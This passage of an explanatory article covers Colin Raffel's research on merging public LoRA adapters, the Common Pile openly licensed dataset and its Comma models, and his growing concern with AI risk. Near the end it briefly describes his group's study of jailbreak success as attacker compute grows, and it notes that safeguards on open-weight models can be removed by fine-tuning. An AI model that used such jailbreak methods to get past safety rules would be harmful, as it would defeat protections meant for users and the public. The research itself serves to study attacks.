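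Raffel's group spent two years trying to use public adapters, according to *Updates, February 2026* (Raffel, 2026). They first tried to merge the adapters into a general model that would keep improving, but after a year they mostly concluded that this approach could not compete with the standard way of developing language models. They spent another year on the easier goal of using old adapters to help with a new task. That didn't really work either, so they published the negative results.

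In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 public LoRA adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. To merge adapters, they chose 30 that did well on the examples and used the same examples to learn how much of each adapter to add. They compared this with training a new adapter on the examples, since anyone who has 100 examples could do that instead.

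| Added to the base model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| 30 public adapters | 65.2% |
| A new adapter for the task | 65.7% |
| The new adapter and 30 public ones | 67.5% |
| The new adapter and 30 filled with random numbers | 67.2% |

The public adapters improved the base model a great deal, but no more than training a new adapter did. Merging both gained another 1.8 points, and nearly all of that gain remained when the researchers replaced the public adapters' contents with random numbers, so little of it came from skills that other people had taught their models. Liu and colleagues suspected that merging made the new adapter less likely to fit the quirks of its 100 examples, though the usual ways of preventing this helped much less.

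Merging 30 randomly chosen adapters with TIES-Merging produced a model that scored no better than the unmodified one. The researchers thought that TIES-Merging might not suit LoRA because it was designed for fully fine-tuned models, and that using many adapters from unknown sources made the problem worse.

Reuse did work when the collection contained adapters that the researchers had trained themselves on closely related tasks. As they removed the most relevant ones, the benefit shrank until the remaining adapters were about as useful as random numbers. An ecosystem might therefore need far more than 958 specialists, or a better way to find the few relevant ones. The public adapters may also have been incompatible with the new ones, but the researchers couldn't tell because the uploaders had recorded too little about how they made them.

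In his newsletter, Raffel mentioned a study by other researchers that was more encouraging for users who have no examples of their own task. It found that model hubs often contain a better fine-tuned version of a popular model, and it proposed an efficient way to search for it. Public collections are therefore useful for finding one good model, a more modest use than combining many of them.

### New base models and rewards for contributors

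An ecosystem could also become outdated. One questioner imagined that people had built thousands of specialists around GPT-2, and then GPT-3 arrived. Raffel said an ecosystem could contain models based on both, and a router could choose between them. Most merging methods would not work across the two groups, though, and he wanted more research on merging models with different architectures.

Feng and colleagues got around this by training a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model to imitate each contributed model. They could then merge the copies. A community could repeat the process whenever a better base model came out, but it would have to pay for the training each time, and a copy may not learn to do everything the contributed model can.

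Another questioner asked how an ecosystem could reward contributors when it is hard to tell how much each model helped. Raffel had no worked-out scheme, but offered an example from Petals, which spreads a large model's layers over volunteers' computers. Petals compresses the layers to make them faster, compresses the results the machines send each other, and chooses a path through the available machines for each request. Users can supply their own adapter and have the network run it on the shared model.

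Petals relies on people lending their graphics processors for free. Raffel said his team had considered giving these volunteers priority access to the system, and that an ecosystem might do the same for people whose models others used often. His group had not built a network in which volunteers ran many different specialists, so nobody had tried rewarding model contributors this way.

The contributors to the 2026 experiment benefited because the combined system usually did better than their own models on the tasks they cared about. In a blind test, outside judges preferred its answers in 70.8% of comparisons. Feng and colleagues also suggested dividing any income according to how much each model adds to the combined system. They found no consistent link between how well a model did alone and how much it helped the group, so paying people for their benchmark scores could reward the wrong contributors.

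## How did open data and AI risk enter his argument?

Raffel's case for a model ecosystem in August 2023 was mostly about cost and steady improvement. During the questions, a listener pointed out that "ecosystem" could mean a collection of many models or a community of many owners. The listener said one company could train all the specialist models and own the whole system, and asked what advantage a community would have over such a company.

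Raffel agreed that a single company could do it. He said he worried a lot about a future in which a few rich, profit-driven institutions controlled such a powerful technology, though he hadn't mentioned this as a motive. He called the worry a gut feeling, and added that things usually go better when people share power and responsibility.

That explains why Raffel wanted a community to be in charge, but not how a community would do better than a company using the same methods. His methods make shared ownership possible, but a single company could also adopt them. It might even find them easier to use, because it could train all its specialist models from one base model and keep good records.

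By April 2025, the main reason Raffel gave for his work was the worry that the power to shape AI might end up "in very few hands", as he put it in the Toronto Life piece, because only the wealthiest companies could afford to train the largest models. His team wanted individuals and smaller organisations to be able to contribute. He thought this mattered more than ever because social and political forces were pushing the world towards consolidation and exclusion.

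The magazine piece leaves out the computing savings that took up much of the 2023 talk. His thinking had probably changed less than this contrast suggests, since a city magazine has more room for politics than a research workshop does, and the 2021 essay had already mentioned corporate power.

### The Common Pile

A community that wants to build models also needs text its members can legally share. Most developers pre-train on text copied from the web, much of it under copyright. EleutherAI published one such collection, the Pile, about four and a half years before its successor, the Common Pile. The Pile included pirated books, and pressure from rights holders eventually forced it offline, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025).

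In June 2025, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released *The Common Pile v0.1*, a replacement made only of openly licensed and public domain text. Raffel was an equal lead author with Kandpal and Lester, who had led his group's work on Git-Theta. The team wanted to find out whether such text was enough to train a good language model.

They counted a licence as open if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. This included the Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or that also require adapted versions to carry the same licence, but excluded licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Public domain text includes books whose copyright has expired and documents written by US federal employees.

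The full dataset holds about 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, Wikipedia, court decisions, parliamentary debates and old books. Computer code makes up 63% of it and US patents another 13%. The team then removed duplicates, badly scanned pages, toxic text and low-quality code, which left 1.8 terabytes for training.

Checking the licences was difficult because people often republish copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to give, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They left out several well-known collections because they were not confident that the licence information came from the copyright holders. For YouTube, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that published their own openly licensed speech, and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

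The team searched 52 snapshots of the web for pages with a Creative Commons notice. A notice might apply only to one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those where all the content had a suitable licence. They also avoided text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

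### How the Comma models performed

The team trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion so they could compare the models with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training length. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Llama 1 | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 2 | Comma, 2 trillion |
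|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 45.8 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue) | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| PIQA (practical physical knowledge) | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 |

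Comma's higher averages come from the programming tests. On the nine tests without code, Llama 1 averages 59.9% against 58.9% for the first Comma model, and Llama 2 averages 62.1% against 60.6% for the second. Comma did worst on HellaSwag, which tends to favour models trained on plenty of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, and the Common Pile has little such text.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the licences, because Meta also made different choices about how to train its models. Kandpal and colleagues came closer with a smaller experiment, in which they trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile averaged 40.8%, compared with 37.6% for the best earlier collection of openly licensed text and 39.6% for the original Pile. But the model trained on FineWeb,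 a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web text, reached 43.7%.

In its announcement of *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI acknowledged the gap but said the idea that unlicensed text drives performance is unjustified. It attributed FineWeb's lead to size, since a larger pool lets developers select text more strictly. This is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. The explanation also does not help developers limited to open licences much, because they have to give up the larger pool.

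The shortage is worse for bigger training runs. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team repeated the first model's training data, which meant training the second model on some sources up to 16 times. They thought a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better. For reference, they included Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3%. Open Future wrongly reported that Comma matched or beat Qwen3 8B.

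At about four bytes per token, the filtered Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion tokens, so training on 36 trillion would take nearly 80 passes through it. Less filtering would leave more text, and the supply is growing, with about half of the full dataset dating from 2020 or later. The Comma models are good evidence that developers could have built models comparable to the small ones of 2023 without unlicensed text, but they do not show that this is true of the largest models, which need far more data.

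Raffel later commented on a study of this trade-off, which found that as models get bigger, adding noisier text works better than repeating clean text. In his June 2026 newsletter (still headed April), he argued that filtering would remain important at any realistic budget, and that making better small models was very important in itself. If he is right, the Common Pile may be most useful for small models, where its limited size matters less.

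### Later versions and outside contributors

EleutherAI called the Common Pile's first release v0.1 because it planned "bigger and better versions". A year later, the project's Hugging Face page still listed only v0.1, and the raw data had last changed in August 2025.

The project invited outsiders to help. Before the release, EleutherAI's *How to Contribute* asked anyone who knew of a suitable source to suggest it on GitHub, and pointed volunteers to a public chat channel. On its website, the Common Pile project still asks people to get in touch through GitHub. It is unclear how many have done so. The paper had 27 authors, one independent and the rest from 13 organisations, so the collaboration was broad, but that doesn't mean it regularly accepted contributions from strangers.

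### Does an open licence settle the copyright problem?

Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who leads the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy at New York University, worried that people would take "openly licensed" to mean free of copyright problems. US courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. If it is, developers don't need permission or an open licence. Otherwise, they have to follow the licence's terms, and most open licences require credit to the original creator.

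It is easy to list the creators whose work is in a dataset, but much harder to say how a model trained on 2 trillion tokens should credit them when it answers a question. Weinberg also asked how many wrongly licensed tokens it would take to spoil a dataset, and whether that number should depend on who owns them.

Kandpal and colleagues admitted much of this. They wrote that tracing a model's output back to particular training texts was an open research problem, and that some laundered text had probably escaped their checks. Creators may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024. A public domain government report may also quote a copyrighted book. Open licences generally permit unforeseen uses, but a creator who chose one may never have considered AI training.

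Open Future thought Weinberg's concerns were valid and that lawmakers would have to protect developers from liability for small mistakes. The Common Pile is still an improvement on using text whose owners gave no permission. It lowers legal risk, but a developer who trains on it cannot promise that the model is free of copyright claims.

Open licences also do little to address Raffel's worry over concentrated power, because the richest companies can use the data too, and add unlicensed text. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative set stricter terms for Institutional Books, a collection of almost a million public domain books released around the same time. Users must give their contact details and agree not to use the books commercially or redistribute them. Open Future argued that such limits would let the people who look after a collection negotiate with large AI companies. But the limits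 would also stop independent groups from sharing the data freely, as open-source projects usually do.

The Common Pile was a test of what open data could do, but Raffel's lab has not restricted itself to openly licensed text. In April 2026, for example, Raffel announced FinePhrase, which uses language models to rewrite FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb.

### The CIFAR interview

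Raffel is not known to have discussed the Common Pile at length in any talk or interview. The closest is Davidson's May 2026 profile for CIFAR, where the claims about the dataset are Davidson's, not Raffel's. Davidson wrote that many companies say they need unauthorised data to keep improving leading models, and that Raffel and his collaborators had "invalidated" this. The results don't support so strong a claim, since Comma matched small models from 2023 and fell well short of a newer one of similar size. The paper more modestly called the dataset a first step.

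Raffel said that a growing concern about "concentration of power among resource-rich companies" had led his group to work on decentralised methods. As AI became more capable, his worries "broadened" and the group put more effort into reducing risks.

He also said the group had developed methods for people to share model updates and combine them continuously. The group had developed such methods, but its attempt to do this with public adapters had mostly failed.

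Davidson also paraphrased Raffel's view that people were relying too much on language models. Raffel suggested that if they keep handing over more of their work and thinking, the consequences could eventually be existential, threatening humanity's survival or its control over its own future. He thought that these risks and more ordinary harms to society often come from the same technical problems, though the profile gives no examples. If so, a lab could work on both without first deciding which is more likely.

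### What he worried about in 2026

Raffel (2026) explained the change more fully in *Updates, January 2026*, part of a newsletter he started that year. He wrote that worry about near-term AI risks had motivated much of his lab's work, including its research on collaborative development. But he thought much of the lab's most influential work had simply been "making language models better", and he increasingly felt that this was not the role he wanted the lab to play. He and his group were discussing how to focus on problems more directly related to finding and reducing risks.

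He had not given up on open development. In the same issue, he noted that companies building the most advanced models divide the work among large teams, each handling a different stage. Open projects sometimes do this without planning it, as when one group publishes a dataset and another trains a model on it. Raffel wondered whether they could coordinate better, but thought deeper collaboration would be tricky and that BLOOM had run into "some pitfalls", which he did not list.

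Raffel suggested that researchers regularly tell each other about unfinished work. This is much less ambitious than the shared repository he proposed in 2021, and it needs no new software. But as he pointed out, it goes against the usual academic practice of keeping quiet until a paper is ready.

Raffel's later newsletters show what he meant by risk. In February, he wrote that language models could now do many parts of his and his students' jobs. He was tempted to use them to speed up research, but feared they would worsen problems he had just seen as a programme chair of ICLR, a machine learning conference with about 20,000 submissions that year. He was also unsure how to train his students now.

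By April Raffel was running small experiments in which language models both produced work and judged it, with no people involved. He called this a form of "rapid disempowerment" and said, without giving figures, that the models often fell into collective delusions. In August he described a delayed paper on how errors build up when language models interact repeatedly, so the evidence was not yet published.

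His group also studied jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. Researchers usually give each attack a fixed number of attempts and count how often it succeeds, but some attacks need far more computing per attempt than others. His students instead measured how the success rate rises with the amount of computing the attacker uses. Raffel saw this as a step towards asking whether an attack is worth its cost to the attacker.

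The June issue also linked to "my worries", a talk Raffel gave at a university he abbreviated as UW. It covered ways AI could make the future worse and what his lab had done about them. He described the talk as informal and speculative because he distrusts people who make very confident predictions. It was the first time he had presented worry as the main motive for his work, although he had told the Berkeley audience about one of those worries three years earlier. His short description is the only known account of what he said.

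Raffel was also looking for technical ways to limit the economic disruption that AI might cause. For about a week he believed that developing small models would help, and he drafted a blog post explaining why. After talking to better-informed people, he doubted nearly all of his reasons and went "back to the drawing board". His earlier case that small specialized models can be cheap and accurate still stood, but he no longer had a good argument that they would protect people's livelihoods.

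Public computing was another possible response to concentrated power. In the same issue he mentioned an analysis of whether countries' computing capacity follows the size of their economies. Some countries had much more capacity than he expected, and he thought Canada might join them if its planned public infrastructure went ahead. Public computing could help with the cost problem he raised in 2021, though he did not propose using it for a community-built model.

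In the August newsletter, the latest known issue, Raffel wrote that he was trying hard to switch to open-weight models in his own work. He said they had become "good enough" and that using them was "probably better aligned with my worldview". Switching makes him less dependent on closed services but gives him no more say in how the models develop. Open weights also complicate his work on jailbreaks, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. He has not explained in the newsletters how he weighs that risk against the danger of leaving AI in a few companies' hands.
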